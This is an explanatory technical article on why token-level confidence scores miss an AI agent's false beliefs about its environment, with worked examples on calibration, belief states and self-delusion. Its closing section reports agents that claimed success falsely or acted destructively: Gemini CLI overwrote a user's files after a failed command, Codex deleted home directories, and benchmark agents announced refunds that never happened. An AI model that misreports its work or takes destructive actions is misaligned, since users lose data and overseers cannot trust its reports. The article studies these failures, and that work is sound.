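# Why token-level confidence misses an AI agent's false beliefs about its environment

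## Agents, environment states and measures of confidence

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, has software carry it out, and reads the result. The action may be a shell command, a database query, a click on a web page or a message to a user. The agent writes its output token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Researchers turn these probabilities into scores of the agent's confidence, hoping that a low score will warn of a mistake. These scores can miss mistakes about the environment, because an agent may be wrong about whether a file has changed or a page has loaded and still give the tokens it writes probabilities near 1.

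Suppose a user asks an agent to raise a timeout in a configuration file from 30 to 60 seconds and to check that nothing breaks. The agent reads the file, finds the line that sets the timeout, and sends a patch to an editing tool. The tool prints "Done" but changes nothing, because a stray space in the patch keeps it from matching any line in the file. The agent says that the timeout is now 60 seconds and runs the project's tests, none of which depends on the timeout. The tests pass, and the agent reports that the task is complete.

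Real tools have behaved much like this. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide for developers, describes a patching tool. After it runs, Python "will always say 'Done!'", whether or not the patch was applied, and signs of trouble appear only in the lines above that word. *Apply Patch*, OpenAI's documentation for a later tool, instead tells developers to return the status "failed" with a short explanation when a patch cannot be applied. The tool in the example gives no sign of failure. A failure with a normal-looking result and no error message is called a silent failure.

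### The agent loop

The agent's history before step $t$, written $h_{t-1}$, consists of the task, the agent's own outputs so far, and everything the tools have returned. The environment state, written $s_{t-1}$, is the actual condition of the files, pages and databases.

1. The agent draws an action $a_t$ from its probabilities $p(a \mid h_{t-1})$.
2. Software executes the action, and the environment moves from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$.
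3. The tool returns an observation $o_t$, which depends on the action and on the new state.
4. The action and the observation join the history, which becomes $h_t$.

In the example, the second stage leaves the file unchanged, the third returns "Done", and the fourth adds a patch and the word "Done" to the history. A patch that worked would have added the same text. Unless the agent opens the file again, "Done" is its only evidence of whether the file changed.

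*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park et al., 2026) describes the loop in nearly these terms, but its "environment state" combines the interaction log, which the agent can read in full, with the database behind the tools, which the agent sees only in part and only through tool calls. The two should have separate names, since the trouble starts when they disagree.

Classical decision theory models acting on a hidden state as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the decision-maker carries an explicit list of probabilities over the possible states. As Oh and colleagues note, a language-model agent has no such list, only an implicit belief in its memory. Researchers therefore infer its belief as the probabilities that its outputs, behaviour or internal activations imply for the possible environment states. The agent above writes that the timeout is 60 and acts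 accordingly, so its implied belief puts most of the probability on a file that does not exist. Such a mismatch between belief and environment state is a state divergence.

### Scores of confidence

Take the moment after "Done". The agent writes the command `pytest tests`, which starts the tests, and suppose it does so in three tokens: `pytest` with probability 0.90, `tests` with 0.95, and a token that ends the command with 0.99. The *token log-probabilities* are the natural logarithms of these numbers: −0.105, −0.051 and −0.010. For an output $y$ of $L$ tokens, the probability of the whole sequence is the product

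$$p(y \mid h) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid h, y_{<i}),$$

here 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.85. Products punish length. A command of thirty tokens with the same average log-probability would have a sequence probability of only 0.19, although the model is no less sure of any one token. The *mean log-probability* removes much of this effect by dividing the sum of the logarithms by the number of tokens:

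$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \ln p(y_i \mid h, y_{<i}) = \frac{-0.167}{3} \approx -0.056.$$

The same quantity with its sign reversed is called the average negative log-likelihood. *Perplexity* is the exponential of that, $e^{0.056} \approx 1.06$. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing among at each position. A model split evenly between two tokens at every position would have a perplexity of 2, and one that gave each token it produced a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

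These scores use only the tokens that the model wrote. *Entropy* also takes in the alternatives:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v) \ln p(v).$$

Suppose the first token is `pytest` with probability 0.90, the start of a command that re-reads the file with probability 0.06, and the start of a question to the user with probability 0.04. The entropy is then 0.39, compared with 1.10 if all three were equally likely. Mean token entropy is the average over all the tokens of an output. Action entropy applies the same formula to whole actions, and it is also 0.39 here because the first token determines which of the three actions will follow. Developers rarely see every alternative, and Oh and colleagues computed entropy from the five most likely tokens at each position. To score a run (a complete attempt at a task), they averaged over the tokens of each turn and then over the turns. Such an average can hide a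 single uncertain turn. If nineteen turns have a negative log-likelihood of 0.05 and one has 1.0, the run's score is about 0.10.

*Stated confidence* is a number that the model writes when asked how sure it is. Oh and colleagues' prompt asks only for a probability from 0.0 to 1.0 that the current response or action is correct. A run's stated confidence is the mean of the answers $c_t$ over its $T$ turns, so answers of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0 give $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t c_t = 0.9$. Stated confidence is separate from token-level confidence, even though the model writes the number in tokens. A model may write "0.9" while giving those tokens a probability of only 0.4.

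The last score is computed from *repeated samples*. If the model chooses its next action ten times from the same history, and eight of the choices are to run the tests, one is to re-read the file and one is to ask the user, then the share of the most common choice is 0.8 and the entropy over the three groups is 0.64. Both numbers depend on which samples are counted as the same. Plain answers can be grouped by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together. Actions are harder to group because, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, two different database queries may return the same result, and two identical calls may return different results once the environment has changed.

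Stated confidence and agreement between samples can be measured from the model's text alone. Log-probabilities, perplexity and token entropy require token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log-probabilities unless they turn off the model's reasoning, which is not possible with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic lets developers call Claude models through OpenAI's software, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists log-probability requests as "Ignored" and the matching field of the reply as "Always empty".

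In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform. When J_Kvt asked why they were missing, in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the reply was that the 3.X models no longer return them. Researchers who need log-probabilities have to choose models that provide them. Oh and colleagues picked GPT-4.1 because it was one of the few proprietary models that still did.

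### Calibration and ranking

A score $c$ is calibrated if confidence matches frequency. Among all the cases that receive a score of 0.8, 80% should turn out right:

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right case and 0 for a wrong one. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ cases into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of cases $n_m$ in each:

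$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

Suppose an agent makes ten edits. Five receive a score of 0.9, and four of those are right. The other five receive 0.6, and two of those are right. The gaps between score and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is their average, 0.15.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right case has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. For example, six right and four wrong edits make 24 right-wrong pairs. If the right edit scores higher in 12 pairs and ties in 10, the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

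If every edit instead gets a constant score of 0.6, the scores are perfectly calibrated, because six of the ten edits are right. The ECE is zero, which is better than the ECE of the original scores. But every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5 and nobody could use the scores to find the four bad edits. Conversely, halving all the original scores raises the ECE to 0.225 but leaves the AUROC at 0.71, because the order does not change.

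Perplexity and entropy are not probabilities of being right, so calibration does not apply to them until someone fits a conversion on past cases. AUROC applies directly once the sign is reversed, but Lin and colleagues describe a weakness in it. Long outputs accumulate more log-loss, so if they are also wrong more often, a summed log-probability will look informative merely because it tracks length. Dividing by length only reduces the problem, and agents' runs vary greatly in length. A raw token score also depends on how one combines the tokens, and *I-CALM* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer stated confidence when a model has to decide whether to answer.

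### What the score is supposed to predict

So far, $Y$ is unspecified. "Right" can mean that the agent's belief about the environment state is true, that this action is correct, or that the run succeeds. Researchers may test the same score against any of these labels, and a good result on one does not carry over to the others. The labels can differ even in the configuration file example.

| After the patch fails silently | Belief about the file | Next action | Run |
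|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs the tests and reports success | False | Wrong | Fails |
| The agent re-reads the file, sees 30, and sends a corrected patch | True | Right | Succeeds |
| The agent re-reads the file, sees 30, and overwrites the whole file with one line | True | Wrong | Fails |
| The agent runs the tests; a deployment script then rebuilds the file from a template that already has 60 | False | Wrong | Succeeds |

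The third row shows a true belief with a bad action, and the fourth shows a false belief with a lucky success. A score that predicted success perfectly would be high in the fourth case, so anyone using it to detect false beliefs would miss that one.

The middle label is the hardest to define. The table labels running the tests as wrong because a person who knew what was in the file would have fixed it first. If a step only has to achieve its local goal, running the tests was right, because the tests ran. Lin and colleagues discuss a third convention, which counts a step as successful as long as the run can still end well. Running the tests is also right by that standard, since the agent could go back and look at the file. An AUROC for "step correctness" therefore means little unless one knows how the researchers labelled the steps.

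Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step also does not reliably give the probability that the whole run succeeds. Lin and colleagues show this with a run of two steps, both decided by the same toss of a fair coin. A confidence of ½ in each step is perfectly calibrated, and the product is ¼. But the run succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails. Multiplying also assumes that no failed step can be repaired, an assumption that breaks when an agent re-sends a failed patch.

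### Scores as triggers for deferral

Developers want these scores as a trigger for deferral, because an agent that works alone should sometimes stop and ask a person, or hand over control. *ReDAct* (2026) takes an action proposed by a small model, computes its sequence probability, perplexity or mean token entropy, and accepts the action only if the uncertainty falls below a threshold. *LoMASA* (2026), a sales assistant that prepares price quotes, delegates based on thresholds on calibrated log-probabilities, with a human as the last stage. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) uses token entropy, or the margin between the most likely next tokens, as running evidence that an agent should escalate, and can stop the model mid-output. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) uses agreement between samples, entropy over answers and token probabilities as interchangeable inputs to one deferral rule,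 which does not require the input to be calibrated.

Even a good estimate of risk would not determine when to intervene. Sending an email to the wrong person is harder to undo than opening the wrong file, so Lin and colleagues propose that designers compare the expected benefit of intervening now with that of letting the agent continue. But the designs above all start from the score, which indicates high confidence in the example. If the threshold is a perplexity of 1.2, the command `pytest tests`, at 1.06, falls below it, so the software runs the command without asking anyone and the timeout stays at 30 seconds.

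## How a confident action can rest on a false belief

The command `pytest tests` has a perplexity of 1.06 whether or not the patch changed the file, because the agent's history is the same in both cases. Decision theory separates what a decision-maker does from what it believes about a hidden state, which makes it possible to work out how much a confident action reveals about the belief behind it.

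### Belief states

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) considers a robot navigating an office building. Its movements sometimes fail, and its sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner. The robot's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions and a reward for each action in each state. A transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$ gives the probability of observation $o$ after action $a$ leads to state $s'$. The robot receives only $o$, so it can't observe the state directly.

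The robot's software has two parts. A state estimator maintains a belief state $b$, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and a policy chooses an action on the basis of $b$. After each action and observation, the estimator applies Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum predicts where the action led, the factor $O$ weights each prediction by how well it fits the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

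A robot that records only the most probable state can't tell from that record when it is lost and should read a sign or ask for directions. A full belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state, shows how uncertain the robot is. If the estimator computes the belief state correctly, the robot doesn't need the rest of its history, because more detail about past actions and observations wouldn't help to locate it now.

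Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a robot in a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and if the robot runs into a wall, it stays where it is. The robot starts with equal belief in squares 1, 2 and 4. If it moves east and does not see the goal, its beliefs in those squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east without seeing the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74.

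A language-model agent has no state estimator, so its belief about the environment's state is only implicit. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) starts from true environment states, such as database contents, but then replaces them with the conversation history because an agent's choices are already a function of that history. This suits a study of how consistently an agent behaves, but it removes the database from the model, so a perfectly consistent agent may still be wrong about the database every time.

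*Agent-BRACE* (2026) restores the division between estimator and policy by training two models together. One writes down a belief with probabilities in words, and the other acts. The classical guarantees still do not carry over. Lin and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule needs known transition and observation functions, and a language-model agent generally has neither.

### Action entropy, belief entropy and belief error

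A belief state $b$ lets us define two quantities to compare with action entropy, written $H(A \mid h)$ for an agent with history $h$. Belief entropy, $H(S \mid h) = -\sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s)$, is the entropy of the agent's belief over possible environment states. Belief error, $1 - b(s^*)$, is the probability that the belief gives to states other than the actual state $s^*$. Entropies from here on are in bits, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1.

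In the corridor, belief entropy falls from 1.58 bits at the start to 1.37 after one move and 1.08 after two. The belief error is then 0.26 if the robot stands in square 4 and 0.84 if it stands in square 2. A robot programmed to always move east has zero action entropy throughout.

An inequality describes the link between action entropy and belief entropy. Suppose that an agent acts by way of a believed state: it draws a state $s$ from its belief and then an action from the probabilities $\pi(a \mid s,h)$ that it would use if $s$ were true. Its overall action probabilities are

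$$p(a \mid h) = \sum_s b(s)\,\pi(a \mid s,h).$$

The mutual information $I(A;S \mid h)$ is the average number of bits by which learning the believed state would reduce uncertainty about the action, and equally the other way round. Standard identities then give

$$H(A \mid h) = I(A;S \mid h) + H(A \mid S,h) \;\ge\; I(A;S \mid h),$$

$$H(S \mid h) = I(A;S \mid h) + H(S \mid A,h).$$

By the first line, an action with low entropy can depend only slightly on the believed state. But low action entropy does not limit the last term of the second line, the uncertainty about the state that remains once the action is known. Belief entropy can therefore be arbitrarily large even when action entropy is close to zero.

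In these formulas, $S$ is the state the agent believes to be real. If $S$ were the actual state instead, the mutual information would be exactly zero, because the agent has access to the file only through its history $h$. Once $h$ is fixed, the file's true contents don't affect the probability of any token.

### The file edit in numbers

In the earlier example of the agent that edits a timeout, the tool might print "Done" after every successful edit and after half of the failed ones. If 4% of edits fail, then in 1,000 edits the tool prints "Done" after all 960 successes and 20 of the 40 failures. The chance that an edit failed, given "Done", is therefore 20 in 980, or about 2%. If 40% of edits fail, the chance is 200 in 800, or 25%.

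An agent that knows these rates and reasons correctly has a belief entropy of 0.14 bits in the first case and 0.81 in the second, but it may choose its next action the same way in both. If it has learned that tests follow edits, it may run the tests with probability 0.99 and re-read the file with probability 0.01, whichever state it believes in. Its action entropy is then 0.08 bits at either failure rate. By the inequality, its choice of action could have reflected at most 0.08 of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and in this case it reflected none.

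If the agent falsely assumes that "Done" never follows a failed edit, then by Bayes' rule, seeing "Done" makes it completely certain that the file changed.

| Failure rate and assumption | Believed chance of failure after "Done" | Actual share of failures | Belief entropy | Action entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, correct rates | 2% | 2% | 0.14 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 40%, correct rates | 25% | 25% | 0.81 bits | 0.08 bits |
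| 40%, "Done" never follows a failure | 0% | 25% | 0 bits | 0.08 bits |

In the last row, the agent is certain of its belief but wrong a quarter of the time. Even someone who could read the belief directly would find no doubt in it. Belief entropy measures how unsure the agent is, so it can reveal errors only to the extent that the agent understands its tools correctly.

If a different agent runs the tests when it believes that the file changed and re-sends the patch when it believes otherwise, its action entropy equals its belief entropy, 0.14 or 0.81 bits. The first agent's action entropy doesn't reveal its uncertainty about the file because it takes the same action under either belief.

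Even a better agent may not show its doubt in its action probabilities, because an ideal decision-maker has no need to randomize. Suppose re-reading the file carries a loss of 1, an unnoticed failure carries a loss of 20, and re-reading always reveals a failure. The agent should then re-read whenever the chance of failure exceeds 5%. It runs the tests when that chance is 2% and re-reads when it is 25%, each time with probability 1. Its doubt changes which action it takes, but its action entropy is zero in both cases.

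The prediction for a single token can also stay the same while the uncertainty of the belief behind it changes. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. Before seeing any symbols, a reader gives each of the three positions in the pattern a probability of one third. After "10", the reader knows that the next symbol is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal chances. After "01", the reader is certain that the random bit comes next. Belief entropy is 1.58 bits at the start, 1 bit after "10" and 0 bits after "01", but the prediction for the next symbol is fifty-fifty in all three cases.

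Shai and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on another source with this property. The source has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. Using linear regression, they recovered the belief states from the network's internal activations. Distances between the recovered states matched distances between the correct beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) far better than they matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The recovery worked when they combined all the layers but failed on the last layer alone, just before the network computes its token probabilities. A small network trained on an artificial source differs greatly from an agent with a file system, but the result shows that a model can represent a distinction about a hidden state that its next-token probabilities omit.

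### Identical histories and ignored evidence

State divergence can arise in two ways, and the difference matters for what a score could ever detect. In the file edit, the history is identical in the world where the patch worked and the world where it failed. Perplexity, entropy, stated confidence and agreement between samples are all computed from that history, perhaps with some random sampling. So are the model's activations. For any such score $c$,

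$$\Pr(c \mid h, \text{changed}) = \Pr(c \mid h, \text{unchanged}) = \Pr(c \mid h),$$

and among runs that share the history, its AUROC is 0.5. No better formula or larger model will change this. The agent has to do something that makes the histories differ, such as opening the file.

A score can still be useful across different histories. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits with each of two tools. Both tools report "Done" every time, but 2 of the first tool's edits fail and 25 of the second's do. A score that reflects only the tool's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.75 over all 200 edits, although it gives every edit by the same tool the same value. An AUROC well above 0.5 therefore doesn't show that a score can tell a tool's failed edits from its successful ones. The score in this example may be enough for a developer who wants to know which tool needs checking.

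In other cases the history contains evidence that the agent ignores. OpenAI's older patching tool, for example, prints signs of trouble above its final "Done!", and an agent that relies only on that last word misses them. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) uses the term "belief inertia" for this sort of failure, in which an agent's beliefs don't follow its observations. A confidence score could detect the error here, because the warning makes the text different from what the agent would see if the patch had succeeded, and the model's probabilities might differ too. But an agent that ignores the warning may run the tests just as confidently as if the warning were absent.

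A correct belief also does not guarantee a suitable action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that a model in a simulated grid world can act poorly even though information relevant to the task remains available inside it.

An agent can also lose the evidence it ignored. Long runs don't fit in a model's context, so many agents write notes and discard the original outputs. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticizes existing memory systems for storing conclusions from noisy observations as settled facts. If the note reads "timeout set to 60" and the warning lines are gone, the agent's history is now the same as it would be after a successful edit. Checking the notes can't reveal the mistake, though checking the full tool output earlier could have.

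### When an agent's own text becomes evidence

After "Done", the agent writes that the timeout is now 60 seconds. That sentence becomes part of the history from which the model predicts everything that follows. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains how a model that has learned to imitate people can mistake its own output for evidence about the world.

Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and results, but the records do not include what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that each box is chosen half the time and that the chosen box always holds the prize.

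When the model chooses for itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. It then predicts what comes next, given that somebody opened box 1. In its training data, whoever opened box 1 knew that the prize was there, so the model assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, although the correct probability is still one half. It would have assigned the same probability to box 2 if it had picked that box instead.

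The mistake is to update on an action as though someone with knowledge had taken it. Write $\theta$ for the hidden fact, $a$ for the action and $o$ for the observation that follows. The two updates are

$$P(\theta \mid a,o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta,a),$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a),o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta,a).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$, from the theory of causality, marks an action that the model itself took. The correct update, on the second line, omits the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ because the mere fact that an agent acted gives it no new information about $\theta$. The agent may still learn from the effects of its actions.

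Ortega and colleagues also simulate a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The imitated expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. When the model treats its own pulls as evidence, each pull multiplies the odds that the chosen arm is the best, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A pull that pays nothing should cut those odds to a third, but the two factors together double them. In one printed run, the model pulls the same wrong arm 18 times in a row and collects 5 rewards in 20 rounds. Two of the three printed runs of this model settle on a wrong arm, whereas all three runs with the correct update end on the right one.

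We can do a similar calculation for the file edit, using made-up rates. Suppose people write "the timeout is now 60 seconds" after 90% of successful edits and 5% of failed ones, because they usually check first. An agent that thinks its edit has a 25% chance of having failed writes the sentence, then counts it as evidence as if a person had written it. Its probability of failure drops to 1.8%, and its belief entropy falls from 0.81 to 0.13 bits, although it has observed nothing new. If it repeats the claim in a progress summary and counts that as independent evidence, the probability drops to 0.1%. Any confidence measure that tracks the agent's belief will therefore rise each time the agent repeats the claim and counts it as new evidence.

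How much this matters in practice depends on the observations. According to Ortega and colleagues, the two updates hardly differ when observations are very informative about the hidden fact, but they can differ greatly when observations are ambiguous and the agent cannot gather more. A listing of the file would show what the timeout is, whatever the agent had written before. The word "Done" is ambiguous enough that the agent's own sentence can determine what it believes about the timeout.

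Training also affects how often a model treats its own guesses as evidence. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that guesses that a paper's author is called Maxwell, then takes that guess as a reason to keep using the name. They argue that a larger model trained on more of the same data would have the same problem, because it comes from what the data leave out. But they prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results removes such delusions in the limit, and in simple games they found fewer of them after retraining. Developers train current agents extensively on their own attempts at tasks, so the effect should be weaker in these agents than in a pure imitator. However, this remedy depends on feedback from the environment. If a training task rewards the report "timeout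 set to 60" and nobody checks the file, the agent isn't corrected when the report is false.

### Uncertainty about actions and about observations

Oh and colleagues offer a formula for the uncertainty of a whole run that makes room for the environment. Write $A_i$ for the action at turn $i$, $O_i$ for the observation and $E_i$ for the environment state in their broad sense, interaction log included. With entropy or negative log-probability as the measure $U$, the uncertainty of a run $F_{\le T}$ of $T$ turns is a sum:

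$$U(F_{\le T}) = U(E_0,O_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl[\,U(A_i \mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1}) + U(O_i \mid A_i,E_i)\,\bigr].$$

The term outside the sum covers the task and the user's opening request. The terms inside the brackets cover uncertainty about what the agent will do and about what the tool or user will return.

The scores computed from token probabilities average only the action term, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i U(A_i \mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1})$. They omit the terms for the opening request and the observations. In the file edit, a successful patch always produces "Done", which is 0 bits of uncertainty, and a failed one produces it half the time, which is 1 bit. The observation term therefore averages 0.04 bits when 4% of edits fail and 0.4 bits when 40% fail, while the action term stays at 0.08 bits. As Lin and colleagues note, the sum of the action terms is not even the entropy of the action sequence, because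 each term is conditional on observations that the total leaves out.

In their formula, Oh and colleagues also assume that the previous state and the action fully determine the next environment state, which may not hold when actions fail silently. They accept that the next state may be random in general. If an edit only sometimes takes effect, the sum needs another term for the uncertainty about whether it did. In the example, that term is 0.24 bits at the lower failure rate and 0.97 bits at the higher. Oh and colleagues also acknowledge that their formulation may not suit unreliable observations, which would require an explicit model of how far to trust each tool.

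Developers could try to estimate the missing observation term by feeding the tool's output back to the model and measuring the probability the model assigns to it. Oh and colleagues tried this with user messages on a customer-service benchmark, and the agent's estimates differed markedly from the probabilities of the model that had written the messages. Even perfect estimates would not separate a successful edit from a failed one that also returned "Done". When 40% of edits fail, "Done" appears after 80% of all edits, so its surprise value is $-\log_2 0.8$, or 0.32 bits, whether or not the edit worked. A good observation term would show that this tool is less predictable than another, but it would not identify the individual failure.

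### Why one model cannot show what it does not know

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or ambiguity in the task, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. An agent's uncertainty about a file is mostly epistemic, because the file has definite contents and the agent could read it. A way to measure this epistemic part from the token probabilities would be convenient.

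The usual definition shows why that fails. Take many models with different parameters $\theta$, each weighted by how well it fits the training data. The entropy of their average prediction splits into two parts:

$$H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\bigr] + I(y;\theta \mid x).$$

The first part is the average entropy of the individual models. The second is their disagreement, which measures epistemic uncertainty. For example, if one of two equally weighted models gives a probability of 0.99 that the file changed and the other gives 0.01, the average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model alone has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the other 0.92 bits are epistemic. A developer who has only the first model would measure 0.08 bits and no disagreement. Lin and colleagues make the general point that a deployed language model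 is a single set of parameters, so the second part is zero by construction and all remaining uncertainty is counted as chance, even where it reflects missing knowledge.

Training several models helps reveal a false belief only if some of them don't share it. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, fitted an ensemble of models to data with a pattern the ensemble could not capture, and it settled on confident but wrong predictions. Similarly, ten agents that had all learned that "Done" means success would agree that the failed edit had worked.

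Calibration does not solve this problem either. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a model gives heads a probability of 50%. It may know that the coin is fair, or it may be unable to tell apart two coins with opposite biases. The model is calibrated in both cases, but only in the first does it know everything it could about the coin. The agent that gives failure a probability of 25% after "Done" is like the model with two coins, because it is right about how often the edits fail but doesn't know which ones failed.

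Johnson and colleagues propose a way to measure such ignorance, which is to train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question. If seeing one answer helps the model to predict the other, it did not know the answer. For an answer $y$ to a question $x$, they compute

$$\hat V(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\,\bigl[p(y \mid y,x) - p(y \mid x)\bigr],$$

where $p(y \mid y,x)$ is the probability of $y$ as the second answer when the first was also $y$. For a fair coin, one toss says nothing about the next, so the result is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5), or zero. For two indistinguishable coins that land heads 90% and 10% of the time, a first head raises the probability of a second to 0.82, and the result is 0.16. Two readings of the edited file always agree, so after "Done" the formula gives 0.75 × (1 − 0.75), or 0.19, which is all the variance there is. In other words, none of the agent's uncertainty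 about the file is chance. The method requires training data with two answers per question, in this case two readings of the same file, and a finished model trained on single answers does not supply them.

A model's activations may contain more information than its output. Lin and colleagues cite work in which small classifiers, trained on a model's internal states, separated questions that nobody could answer from questions that a larger model could answer. However, this estimate is indirect and requires training on labelled cases.

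### When token probabilities do express a belief

Token probabilities can reflect an agent's belief about its environment when the tokens report that belief. Suppose we ask the agent a yes-or-no question, whether the file now contains the new timeout, and it answers "yes" exactly when that is the state it believes in. The believed state then determines the answer, so $I(A;S \mid h)$ equals $H(S \mid h)$ and the inequality becomes an equality. The agent with correct rates gives "yes" a probability of 0.75, and the entropy of its answer is 0.81 bits, the same as that of its belief.

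A false belief can still make the answer unreliable. If the agent assumes that "Done" never follows a failure, it gives "yes" a probability of 1 and is wrong a quarter of the time. It is also an open question whether a real model's answer matches the belief it acts on, and settling it would take experiments that measure both.

Ordinary output also contains statements about the environment, but they are a poor substitute for the question. Once the agent has written "The timeout is now", 60 is almost the only number that fits the user's request, so its high probability depends little on what the file contains. Any doubt the agent has affects whether it begins this sentence or "Let me check the file", and averaging over the sentence's tokens then hides that doubt. If the first of eight tokens has a probability of 0.75 and the other seven have 0.99, the sentence's perplexity is 1.05, slightly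 lower than that of the command `pytest tests`.

Token-level confidence can also be low when the belief is right. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes models that have the right answer but spread their probability over several equally correct phrasings. Johnson and colleagues make the same observation about a question on a digit of π. A particular reply may be improbable because the model lacks knowledge of the digit or because many replies are acceptable. This ambiguity also affects an agent's actions. Oh and colleagues see no way to tell whether high uncertainty at a step reflects missing knowledge or a choice between several valid next steps.

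Suppose the agent did re-read the file and saw 60. It might report this in any of four equally likely phrasings, so its output would have an entropy of 2 bits even though its belief entropy is zero. An entropy threshold would flag this report but let through the command after the failed patch. Grouping the phrasings by meaning, as researchers do with plain answers, reduces the entropy to zero and removes the false alarm. But an agent that trusts "Done" without re-reading the file would also produce four phrasings of one claim, and their grouped entropy would also be zero even though the timeout is still 30 seconds.

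## Records of agents reporting changes that did not happen

In July 2025, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, destroyed a user's files through a mistake much like the failed patch. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, had asked it to rename a directory and move its contents into a new subdirectory. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the agent correctly noted that it could not rename a directory it was inside, and proposed creating the new directory and then moving the files. The command to create the directory failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. According to the database's *Gemini CLI* page, the moves overwrote all but one file, and attempts to undo them reportedly failed.

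When a destination directory does not exist, a move command may rename the file to the directory's name. Each later move to that name then replaces the previous file, which would explain why only one file survived. The agent claimed that the directory existed and also tried to move files into it, which is stronger evidence of a false belief than the claim alone.

Similar accidents have happened with newer models. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most often, the model had tried to change the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory so that it pointed to a temporary directory, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Such cases don't show how often these errors happen, so researchers have compared agents' claims with the environment over many runs.

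### How often failed runs end in a claim of success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared what agents reported with the actual outcomes in 9,876 runs of τ²-bench. In this benchmark, simulated customers ask an agent to change flights, return goods or fix a phone, and a program checks whether the final state is the one the task requires. The runs came from a public leaderboard and covered eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 1,730 of them failed. In one example of false success, an airline agent announced a $686 refund that did not appear in the database.

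To label the failures, Advani searched each closing message for two sets of phrases: those that signal completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or "all set", and those that signal an admission or a handover, such as "I cannot" or "shall I proceed". A failed run counts as a false success if its closing message has a phrase from the first set and none from the second. False successes make up 45% of failures in airline tasks, 47% in retail and 3% in telecom. They total 616 runs, or 36% of all failures and 6% of all runs.

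A human reader checked 200 of the labels, half false successes and half admitted failures, and agreed with 91.5% of them. The check excluded the 361 failures that matched both sets of phrases or neither.

The labels are therefore fairly accurate about how a run ends but less informative about what the agent believed, because the phrases do not show which change is missing. Suppose an agent cancels the right booking, tells the customer that it "has been cancelled", and forgets the refund. The rule counts this as a false success, although what the agent said is true. It would also count a run in which the agent books the wrong flight and correctly tells the customer which flight it booked. That agent's belief about the database is right, but it is mistaken about what the customer wanted.

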